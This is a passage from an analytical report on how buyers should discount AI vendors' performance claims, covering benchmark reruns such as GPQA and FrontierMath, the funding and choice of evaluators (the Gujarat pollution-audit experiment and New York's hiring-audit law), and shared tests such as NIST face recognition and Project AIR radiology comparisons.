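For some claims, the expected bias should be close to zero. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compared published scores with the results of its own runs on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare.

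Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from a third party, which was 2.7 points lower than its own. The other seven scores came from the developers:

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
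| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |

Six of the seven are higher than Epoch's, by 1.1 points on average across all seven. If developers' scores were equally likely to be above or below, six or more of seven would be above about one time in 16. That is suggestive but no more. Epoch tested each model separately, with standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, so a developer would have had to exaggerate by about 4 to 6 points before the test picked it up. Pooling the seven gives an average gap of 1.1 with a standard error of about 1, which fits anything from no exaggeration to about 3 points. (This treats the developers' own scores as free of noise, which they are not. On the other hand, both sides used the same questions, which removes some of the noise.)

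Still, an exaggeration of 1 point, or even 3, is tiny compared with the gaps in drug trials. The seven developers' scores average 78%, and Epoch measured 77%. Dividing the developers' average by 1.49, the ratio from drug trials, would have given 52%, so a buyer would have been much closer to Epoch's figure by accepting the reported scores without a discount.

The agreement is not perfect across all models. Anthropic reported 65% on the same test for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, while Epoch AI got 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch attributed the difference to evaluation settings, such as the wording of the prompt and the "temperature", which controls the randomness in the model's answers. It could not say which setting was responsible because evaluators often don't publish their settings. In a later article, Epoch compared several organisations'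 code for running GPQA and found that nearly all of them worded the question differently. A 10-point gap is therefore possible on a fixed test without anyone cheating, though it seems unusual.

Rerunning a test also cannot show that the test was fair. If a model has seen the questions during training, the developer and the independent tester will both get the same inflated score. Even an accurate score does not justify every claim a company attaches to it. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) suggest asking what exactly a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. In their assessment, GPQA supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in three sciences, but not the claim some developers have made that the model has graduate-level reasoning in general. A buyer can accept the 85.7% score with little discount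 but should give almost no weight to the claim about general reasoning.

### A test that the vendor paid for

The best-known disagreement over a benchmark score concerns FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI created with OpenAI's money. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and can see the solutions to all but 50. Epoch may test any company's model on the problems but needs OpenAI's written permission to share them. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's funding, which many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about. The Decoder reports that the funding became public on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems. Most rival models had solved about 2%, according to TechRepublic's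 *OpenAI’s o3*.

Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap that large, but there are several others. Dataconomy (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had attributed the 25% to "aggressive test-time compute settings", which means letting the model do far more computation on each problem than usual. The version that customers received used less computing power, and Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, explained that the company had optimised it for speed and everyday use. OpenAI had also published a lower figure in December, which matched Epoch's 10%.

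Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold (the software around a model that lets it run code and check its work) and may have tested on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. The choice of problems can't account for the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is about 29 correct answers. Even if all 29 were among the earlier 180, the released model would have scored only about 16% on that set.

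OpenAI therefore does not seem to have published a false number. Its headline figure was the best result, which came from a version that it did not sell at those settings. Customers needed to discount that figure by about 60%, more than either the drug or the education ratio would have suggested, for reasons that had little to do with selective publication.

A more serious worry was that OpenAI could have trained its models on problems it owned. Epoch holds back some problems, so it has been able to test for this on later models. In early 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 hardest problems that OpenAI had access to and 10 of the 20 that it did not, which Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* calls "no evidence of over-fitting". Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the successor model solved 25% of the hardest problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of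 those it did not. On the easier tiers, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI held and 42% of the others. None of the GPT-5.4 differences was statistically significant. But only 53 problems were held back on the easier tiers, so the result there is compatible with anything from a small disadvantage to an advantage of about 25 points on the problems whose solutions OpenAI held. The held-back problems may also be easier or harder than the others. Running a rival company's model on both groups would help to show this, since the rival has seen neither.

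These scores are now out of date, but the set-up still affects results. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a 2026 model, reports 98% on the hardest tier. It also reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. The foundation that runs the benchmark recorded that score using an adapter for the provider's model, and 62.7% using its own standard software (EconoTimes, 2026). Both scores are accurate and come from an independent body. To know which one to expect, a customer has to find out which set-up is closer to the product.

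A fixed test can also contain mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. It corrected 135 of the 350 problems and dropped 12. Scores rose across the board, but the ranking of models stayed similar, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Such errors affect both the vendor's test and the independent one, so agreement between the two doesn't rule them out. They distort the scores themselves more than comparisons between models.

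### Which claims deserve more trust

The GPQA and FrontierMath results suggest that the discount should depend less on the vendor than on how easily somebody else can check the claim. EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, a guide to reading AI test results, recommends looking at who produced a score, whether others can reproduce it and whether it is comparable with anyone else's. By that standard, vendors' claims fall into a rough order.

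Scores on fixed public tests need the smallest discount, because anyone with access to the model can rerun the tests in an afternoon, and vendors know it. A buyer can subtract a point or two, then check whether the tested version and settings are the ones for sale. FrontierMath scores need a slightly larger discount because OpenAI's ownership limits who can run the test.

Accuracy in a named setting, such as an AUROC at three hospitals, is harder to check because outsiders rarely have those hospitals' records, but a buyer can run the system on its own records. For these figures, the change of setting probably deserves a bigger allowance than the vendor's interest, and the buyer should subtract the allowance rather than divide by it. The academic sepsis model, which had no vendor, lost between 0.07 and 0.17 in new settings, so taking about 0.10 off an advertised AUROC is a reasonable start.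 That would have been too little for the first version of Epic's model and too much for the second.

Claims about outcomes in use, such as fewer deaths or fewer missed cancers, need a control group and months of follow-up, and the studies are expensive to repeat. These claims most resemble those from drug trials and school programmes, so keeping about two thirds of the reported effect makes most sense here, if the vendor ran a controlled study. If the vendor only compared results before and after deployment, the buyer should allow for much more uncertainty.

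Reported savings deserve the least trust because they depend on a guess about what would have happened otherwise, and often on what users believe about their own speed. In its trial of experienced programmers, METR (2025) measured a slowdown that it suspected might not hold for other kinds of work or later models. It considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust finding. The programmers' estimates had been wrong by about 40 percentage points. If the buyer in the example learned that the vendor's 30% came from a user survey, and raised the standard deviation of the bias from 8 to 40, the vendor's figure would get about 4% of the weight. The buyer's estimate would then be 15.2%, almost the same as before reading the report. A saving that the vendor timed against a control group, as GitHub did, belongs with the outcome claims.

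The order is only a default. A well-run trial with public data can make an outcome claim more reliable than a benchmark score with undisclosed settings. Any claim about a product whose licence forbids customers to test it should go at the bottom of the list.

### The objection from honest vendors

Discounting is unfair to honest vendors. If buyers cut every reported saving by a third, a company that honestly reports 15% is credited with 10%, while a competitor with an equally good product that reports 22% is credited with about 15%. The honest company loses sales, which gives it a reason to exaggerate too. It also has less reason to pay for a good study, since buyers discount careful and careless trials alike.

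This argument works well against dividing every figure by the same ratio. It has much less force against the weighting method, because that discount depends on the buyer's uncertainty about the bias, which a vendor can reduce. Suppose a second vendor reports a saving of only 20%, also with a standard error of 3, from a study with a published plan, a control group and outside analysts. The buyer expects an exaggeration of 3 points, with a standard deviation of 3. Combining this with the same earlier evidence gives an estimate of 16.6% with a standard deviation of 3.7, against 17.3% and 5.8 for the vendor that reported 30%. The expected savings are nearly the same, but the chance of saving at least 10% is about 96% with the second vendor and 90% with the first, so a cautious buyer would choose the second.

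The second vendor also gains from running a bigger study. An infinitely large one would cut the standard deviation from 3.7 to 2.8, whereas for the first vendor it fell only from 5.8 to 5.7. So the method removes the incentive to spend money on a larger study that nobody else can check, which seems like the right incentive to remove.

The drug evidence gives a little support for making a smaller allowance for the open vendor. Oostrom found a much smaller sponsorship effect after journals began to require trial registration, although other things changed in the same years. There is no comparable evidence for AI yet, so a buyer who gives credit for openness is partly assuming that it reduces bias.

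A vendor's apparent sincerity should not earn it a smaller discount. Wolf told The Hechinger Report that there were probably some cases of fraud among developers of school programmes, but not across the board. "Developers are proud of their products," Wolf said. "They believe in them." People who believe in a product can still choose the test, the weeks and the comparison that show it at its best without feeling that they have misled anyone. Discounting a figure is therefore not an accusation of dishonesty, and a vendor that wants a smaller discount has to give buyers something they can check.

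The objection still partly holds for small companies. A start-up with an excellent product may not be able to afford a registered trial with outside analysts, and the method will rate its product below a slightly worse one from a large competitor with a better study. A buyer can reduce this problem by running its own trial before signing, which is often cheap for software. In the example, the buyer learned far more from even a rough local test with a standard error of 6 than it could have from any further study by the vendor.

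## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A vendor can hire an outside evaluator to help buyers trust its performance figures, but this gives much less assurance than it seems to if the vendor chooses the evaluator, pays the fee and can hire a different one next year.

A vendor's choice of evaluator can bias the result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a mediocre system would pass one evaluation in five, because of chance and differences in test cases. A vendor that confidentially commissions five evaluations and publishes only the best has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of publishing a pass. Payment adds further bias, because evaluators that want repeat business have a reason to be lenient, and those known for strictness will lose clients to rivals.

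### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies grade bonds and other securities by how likely investors are to get their money back, with AAA as the top grade. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies to rate the securities the banks were selling. As Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) recount in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a bank that did not get an AAA from one agency could go to another that would give it. Securities backed by risky mortgages got top ratings, investors relied on them, and the securities collapsed with the housing market.

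The agencies may simply have misjudged the housing market, as many others did, so the collapse does not show that payment caused the errors. Better evidence comes from two studies cited by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Like Oostrom's comparison of drug pairs, this one holds the product fixed and changes who pays.

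Later reforms mostly left this arrangement in place. American laws restricted the other services that auditors and rating agencies could sell to their clients, and a 2008 settlement made banks pay for ratings up front. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

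### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested a change in who chooses and pays the auditor. In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly pollution audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who had to visit three times a year, sample the air and waste water, and send the readings to the state's pollution regulator. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

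The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in the audit years 2009 and 2010. For a randomly chosen 233 of them, the researchers and the regulator changed the system in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, which covered the average cost of the work and left a small margin.
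- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, at the same places in the plant and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

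The other 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors.

#### What the auditors reported

Late in the second year, the colleges took repeat readings at a sample of plants in both groups. The table shows how many readings were within the legal limit according to the auditors and according to the colleges.

| Readings within the legal limit | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
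|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 29 | 5 |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old one, false readings clustered just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors placed 73% of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit, while the colleges' readings placed 19% there. The colleges found 59% of plants over the limit, and the auditors reported 7%.

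Some audit firms worked for both groups at once (15 of 34 in the second year). These firms reported more violations at plants the researchers had assigned them to than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come from more honest firms joining the scheme. Most of these auditors could evidently measure pollution correctly, and whether they reported it depended on who had hired them and whether anyone would check.

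#### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors (95% interval 0.02 to 0.41). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. The regulator seldom took severe action against plants slightly over a limit, but it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. The worst polluters therefore had the most to fear from an honest audit. Without those penalties, more accurate audits might not have changed what the plants did.

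The size of the fall is less certain than the change in the auditors' reports. If the highest 1% of readings are capped, the estimated fall shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network all four researchers belong to, describes the fall as 28%, which is easier to grasp but does not show this uncertainty.

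#### Which change mattered

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Two comparisons, neither randomised, give some clues about two of the changes. Reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other group, when the accuracy bonus began. Firms also reported more accurately at plants still under the old system if one of their clients' readings had recently been repeated.

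Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat readings, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the numbers. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients. They estimate that the system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive.

3ie (2019), which helped to fund the study, reports that the regulator approved the reforms in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so the regulator's staff cannot choose them either. J-PAL does not report whether audits stayed accurate once the system covered the whole state. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the people who repeat the readings might eventually collude with the auditors.

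### Which lessons apply to AI

The conflict of interest is almost the same for AI, because a vendor can shop for a lenient evaluator just as a plant could. The fee causes the same problem too, since an evaluator that charges less than a proper test costs will have to leave something out. Repeat checks could be cheaper for AI than for plants, at least for accuracy figures, but repeating a trial of time savings costs about as much as the original.

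Other features of the Gujarat system are harder to copy. Auditors and colleges used the same instruments to measure the same pollutants against a legal limit, but AI evaluators often have no agreed measure. Mass General Brigham's sepsis predictions had an AUROC of 0.85 or 0.94 depending on which official definition of sepsis was used, so the results of two honest evaluators could differ by more than a vendor would risk exaggerating.

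An AI evaluator depends more on the company's cooperation than a pollution auditor, who can take a sample from the outflow pipe. The AI evaluator usually needs access to the system, its settings and the deployer's records. Kalkar and colleagues report that when Michigan's state auditor asked for data on the system that the state's unemployment agency used, the agency relied on an outside developer to produce the data and failed to provide it in a credible, complete and timely form.

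Random assignment also works best when evaluators are interchangeable. In Gujarat, every certified auditor could do much the same job, and more of them wanted to take part than the scheme needed. But a random draw among AI evaluators could assign a mammography system to a specialist in hiring software. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where auditors need time to get to know a client.

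The most important difference is that Gujarat's auditors had reported false numbers, whereas much of the bias in AI figures seems to come from true numbers that make the product look better than it is. An auditor who checked whether Klarna's assistant had held 2.3 million conversations would probably have confirmed it, without learning how Klarna had converted that figure into the work of 700 agents. Independent evaluators of AI therefore need some control over the comparator, the outcome and the test cases, in addition to checking the arithmetic.

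### A pooled fund for AI evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues propose a system that would give evaluators this control. Independent verification organisations, which are licensed outside bodies, would check whether AI systems meet stated criteria. AI developers would have to pay into a common fund on a sliding scale, and companies that use AI would also contribute as the system grew.

One body would license each evaluator for specified kinds of work and review the quality of its work. A separately governed administrator would collect the money, assign an evaluator to each job and pay it. Evaluators would bid by submitting a test plan. The administrator would judge the plans on quality first and compare costs only among those that were good enough. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right expertise, but it could not pick a replacement.

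Evaluators would be paid for completing stages of the work, regardless of the result. They could not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, a rule modelled on American restrictions on financial auditors. Such services can be worth more than the audit, so an auditor that sells them has a lot to lose by upsetting the client. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. If a company withheld data, the evaluator could report that there was not enough evidence instead of passing the system.

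This untested proposal differs from the Gujarat system in two ways that might matter. A committee would oversee the choice of evaluators, which makes sense when expertise varies but gives companies someone to lobby. Competitive bidding would bring back some of the pressure to cut costs that Gujarat's fixed fee removed.

The full report would go to the company and the licensing body, and a regulator or court could get it if the company had to correct something. Everyone else would get only a short statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits. That could be enough for a hospital to check a vendor's claim, if the statement included the actual figures.

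#### Three precedents

Kalkar and colleagues draw on existing schemes in other industries, but the best-known ones are only partial precedents.

Companies listed on American stock markets must fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit them. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves the board's budget. This shows that a compulsory fund is workable, but the money pays for supervising the auditors, and each company still hires and pays its own auditor. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which the audited party did not hire the auditor directly.

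Since 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fees that help fund its review of their trial results. The FDA decides whether a drug is safe enough to sell, so a company cannot choose another reviewer. However, the company still designs and runs its own trials, and Oostrom found a sponsorship effect in drug trials that included many run under this system. In an AI scheme modeled on this one, independent experts would review evidence that the vendor had produced.

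The Health Effects Institute, which studies the harm done by air pollution, comes closest to independent research. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry fund it jointly and presumably hope for different results, which makes it harder for either to steer the institute. Separate committees, both independent of the funders, oversee and review the research. AI has no obvious equivalent, though a fund paid for by both vendors and hospitals would have some of the same balance.

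Voluntary funds are more fragile. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust.

#### The proposers' own interest

The proposal's four authors are all affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and each also has a post at Humane Intelligence or Civitaas Insights, two companies in the field. A law that required companies to pay for evaluations would create business for organisations like these, and the proposal would widen that market from a handful of AI developers to many of the companies that use AI. This is a reason to scrutinise their claims about how much evaluation is necessary, but a weaker reason to doubt their rules on payment, since the ban on selling advice would cost evaluators money.

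### The law in late 2026

Several American states passed laws on outside evaluation of AI in 2026. Kalkar and colleagues summarise the main ones:

| Law | Passed | What it does | Must companies get an evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222 | May 2026 | Sets up a pilot with up to five approved verification organisations | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Requires yearly outside audits from 2028 | Yes, if they are large frontier developers |
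| California SB 813 | September 2026 | Lets a state agency designate verification organisations, with a 2028 deadline for designation | No |

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The Illinois audits concern catastrophic risks, not how well a product works for a hospital or an employer. Auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers, but the law does not assign any public body to approve them. Developers will presumably choose their own auditors, as Gujarat's plants did.

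Connecticut's pilot is more relevant to the systems that hospitals and employers use. A company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it, which gives it a reason to volunteer, but also a reason to look for the most lenient of the five organisations. In California, a separate law (AB 1405) requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Bills in Congress would require federal assessments, but these too concern catastrophic risks at the largest developers, and none has become law.

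The European Union's AI Act covers many more kinds of deployed system, including software for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. It classes these as high-risk, but for most of them the provider checks its own compliance without an outside body. Providers also measure a system's accuracy themselves, and have to state it in the instructions for use. Medical software often needs approval from an outside body under existing medical device rules, but the manufacturer chooses that body and pays its fees.

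None of these laws would have required an outside check on the figures reported for Klarna (700 agents), Penda (16%) or ShotSpotter (97%). The American laws mostly concern rare disasters, and the European one mostly concerns whether a provider has followed the required procedures. They largely don't cover a hospital's announcement of how many hours its new software saves.

### New York City's hiring audits

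Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to get a yearly outside audit for bias by sex and race. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the employer, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor. Employers must also post a summary of the audit on their websites and tell candidates about the tool.

The audits measure bias, not accuracy. The main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 divided by 0.50, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law does not set a minimum.

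#### Few employers posted audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

The other employers may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule human judgement. Two employers can therefore use identical software and only one may need an audit. An employer may also have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and decided not to post it. In Gujarat, the type of product and the volume of waste water determined which plants needed an audit, and about 70% of those plants filed one.

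An employer with a poor result has good reason not to post it. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, whereas a posted ratio of 0.6 could help rejected candidates sue for discrimination.

#### What the audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies had posted one, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to manage applications. (Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination, so they have a side in this debate too. They published their data and code, which makes their counts easy to check.)

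Some of the audits could not have detected bias. In at least one, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. In another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. The law also lets an employer rely on pooled data from other employers that use the same tool, so an audit may include little or no data from the employer that posted it.

Missing data was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several audits most had not. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could be if all the applicants with missing data belonged to one group and the tool had rejected them. Under that extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, compared with 28% under a milder one.

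One auditor rated tools as having "passed" various standards even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this firm failed a tool. Readers cannot tell whether every tool passed or whether employers whose tools failed did not publish their audits. Still, 53% of all the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8, so auditors did report some unfavourable numbers. The most serious weakness may be that employers can decide whether to have an audit and whether to post it.

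#### What the city checked

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The staff also made calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department.

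DLA Piper, a law firm, advises employers on such rules, so it benefits if they worry about penalties. The 17 problems are also only potential violations. Even so, a reviewer who finds one problem where another finds 17 is unlikely to deter a careless auditor. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

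In New York, as in Gujarat before the experiment, audited parties choose their auditors and the regulator hardly checks the reports. New York is weaker evidence than the experiment because it has no comparison group and nobody knows how many employers the law covers. But it shows that requiring an independent audit is not enough to produce a reliable one.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

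In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they would place independent evaluators inside their companies, with "employee-like" privileges and access to models before release. Anthropic then partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice.

The arrangement addresses a real problem, since outside evaluators have often had little information about the models and very little time. Someone inside the company can see test results it would never publish, including those from failed versions and discarded runs. That access could be more useful for detecting selective reporting than a strictly independent test of the finished product.

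However, the company still decides whom to invite and on what terms. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing findings had begun by the autumn. They consider Anthropic's October promise of "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks" vague. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish can help it fix problems, but the public learns only what the company is willing to release. If the company can also end the contract, evaluators may soften their findings without being asked.

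These evaluators are also meant to examine risks, and nothing in the commitments suggests that they will check a customer's claim to have halved its costs with a model. A vendor could still benefit, since buyers may assume that independent experts have also approved the product's advertised performance.

### Cost, expertise and standards

The cost of a compulsory scheme is hard to estimate, because nobody has run one for AI. A Gujarat audit followed a standard procedure and cost about $900, whereas a randomised trial of a clinical tool needs months of work and thousands of patients. Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers should pay, since they profit from the products and know most about the risks. Developers would presumably pass some of the cost on to customers through higher prices. Sliding-scale fees would help small vendors but would not reduce the staff time an evaluation takes.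 Kalkar and colleagues would limit compulsory evaluation to uses that could do serious harm, so a model might need it to screen job applicants but would not need it to draft emails.

A shortage of expertise may limit independent evaluation more than a shortage of money. Few people are qualified to evaluate AI systems, and many of them work for the companies they would evaluate. Many also share professional networks and opinions about AI, so removing the financial conflict would not make them fully independent. Nobody is yet responsible for certifying evaluators, and a law that suddenly required thousands of evaluations would probably produce many poor ones, as seems to have happened in New York.

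Standards are slow to write, while leading AI developers release a new model about every two months. A scheme that took a year to assess each product would mostly report on products customers no longer use.

The lack of standards is a weaker objection to checking performance claims than to certifying safety, which requires agreement on what counts as safe. A vendor that advertises an AUROC of 0.85 has already chosen the measure, so an evaluator can ask for the test conditions and repeat the test on new patients. The independent test of Epic's second sepsis model did roughly this.

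Evaluators also do not have to check every claim. In Gujarat, the colleges repeated one reading in five. Suppose 200 vendors publish figures each year and evaluators can check 20 vendors, chosen at random. Each vendor then has a 10% chance of being checked. If exaggerating earns a vendor $1 million, the penalty for being caught has to exceed $10 million to make honesty more profitable. If evaluators could check 100 vendors, a penalty just above $2 million would be enough. The fewer vendors evaluators can check, the heavier the penalties for false claims have to be.

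## Shared tests, advance registration and penalties for false claims

Changing who pays the evaluator requires a common fund and probably a law to finance it. Other remedies leave those payments unchanged and remove some of the choices a vendor or deployer can use to make a figure look better. Outsiders can run the same test on every product, sponsors can declare their plans in advance, customers can insist on the right to test products and publish the results, and governments can punish false claims.

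### One hidden test for every product

A vendor that runs its own test chooses the cases, the comparator and the definition of a correct answer. In a shared test, an outside organiser makes these choices, uses the same ones for every product, and keeps the data secret so vendors can't train their systems on it.

The best-known example is in face recognition. Developers anywhere in the world can submit finished software free of charge to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST runs it on its own computers over millions of photographs that the developers never see, from sources such as visa applications and police records, and publishes each algorithm's error rates under the developer's name. In a 2018 test on 26.6 million photographs, the best algorithm failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% in 2014.

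NIST also publishes results that vendors have little reason to advertise. In 2019 it tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers and found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and Black faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

Face recognition suits this kind of test because government records already show who is in each photograph, which leaves little room for the disputes that make sepsis alarms hard to score. But developers decide whether to take part and which algorithm to submit, and they may submit a prototype that they don't sell. Amazon, which had been marketing face recognition to police, did not submit its software for the 2019 study and argued that its cloud service did not fit the test. NIST also reports results for several kinds of photograph, so a vendor can quote only its best result. A low error rate on visa photographs is a poor predictor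 of the error rate on blurred stills from a shop camera.

#### Project AIR

Kicky van Leeuwen, who led the 2021 count of radiology products without published evidence, also led a Dutch effort to compare such products. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists in Europe ramp up testing of AI* summarises the results, which *Radiology* published in January 2024. The team ran seven products that look for lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer, on the same 386 chest X-rays from Dutch institutions. Seventeen radiologists and trainees also read the X-rays.

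The human readers had an average AUROC of 0.81. Annalise Enterprise CXR, Lunit's Insight CXR, Milvue's Suite-SmartUrgences and Oxipit's ChestEye did significantly better, with AUROCs from 0.86 to 0.93. The other three products, from Infervision, Siemens Healthineers and Vuno, did not. With 386 images, the margin of error on each AUROC is probably 0.03 or 0.04, so the order of products with similar scores is uncertain. The comparison also depends on the readers' expertise, and a hospital with specialist chest radiologists may do better than 0.81 without any software.

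Two more products estimate a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand. On 326 images, their typical errors were 0.57 and 0.63 years, and those of three experienced radiologists were 0.68 years, which the team counted as no observable difference. (AuntMinnie's opening sentence describes these two products as having fallen short, although their errors were if anything slightly smaller.)

The team has kept the main set of images confidential so that it can test later versions, but outsiders therefore cannot check the answers for mistakes. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems only when it audited its own test.

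#### Vendors that stay away

Project AIR invited 17 vendors and assessed products from eight. AuntMinnie does not name the other nine or explain why they are missing. Manufacturers also withdrew from the eye-screening comparisons described earlier, so missing vendors are a common problem with voluntary tests.

The absences do not affect how the participating products rank against each other, but they make it much harder to know how those products compare with the rest of the market. Four of the seven nodule products (57%) beat the human readers. If each of the nine missing vendors sold one nodule product, the true share could be as low as 25% (4 of 16) if none of those products could beat the readers, or as high as 81% (13 of 16) if all of them could. A product that came fifth of seven might be below average for the market or well above it.

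In theory, nearly every vendor should end up joining a voluntary test. If buyers assume the worst about vendors that stay away, the best of the absent vendors gains by joining, then the next best, until only the weakest are left out. Buyers can only make that assumption if they know which vendors the organisers invited. Organisers could easily publish the names of those that declined, with their reasons. Some reasons will be innocent, such as plans to withdraw the product soon. Van Leeuwen and colleagues go further and suggest that radiology departments refuse to buy from vendors that do not take part in such comparisons.

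### Declaring the plan in advance

A common test does not govern studies that vendors or deployers run themselves. The usual remedy for those studies is registration, which means publishing a study's plan, especially its main outcome, before anyone knows the results. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the current guideline on reporting randomised trials, calls for researchers to register a trial before they assign any participant to a group.

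If a treatment does nothing and a trial measures 10 unrelated outcomes, there is a 22% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant benefit. With 20 outcomes, the chance is 40%. Researchers who can choose the main outcome after seeing the results will therefore often have a benefit to report, even if the treatment does nothing.

#### Heart trials before and after 2000

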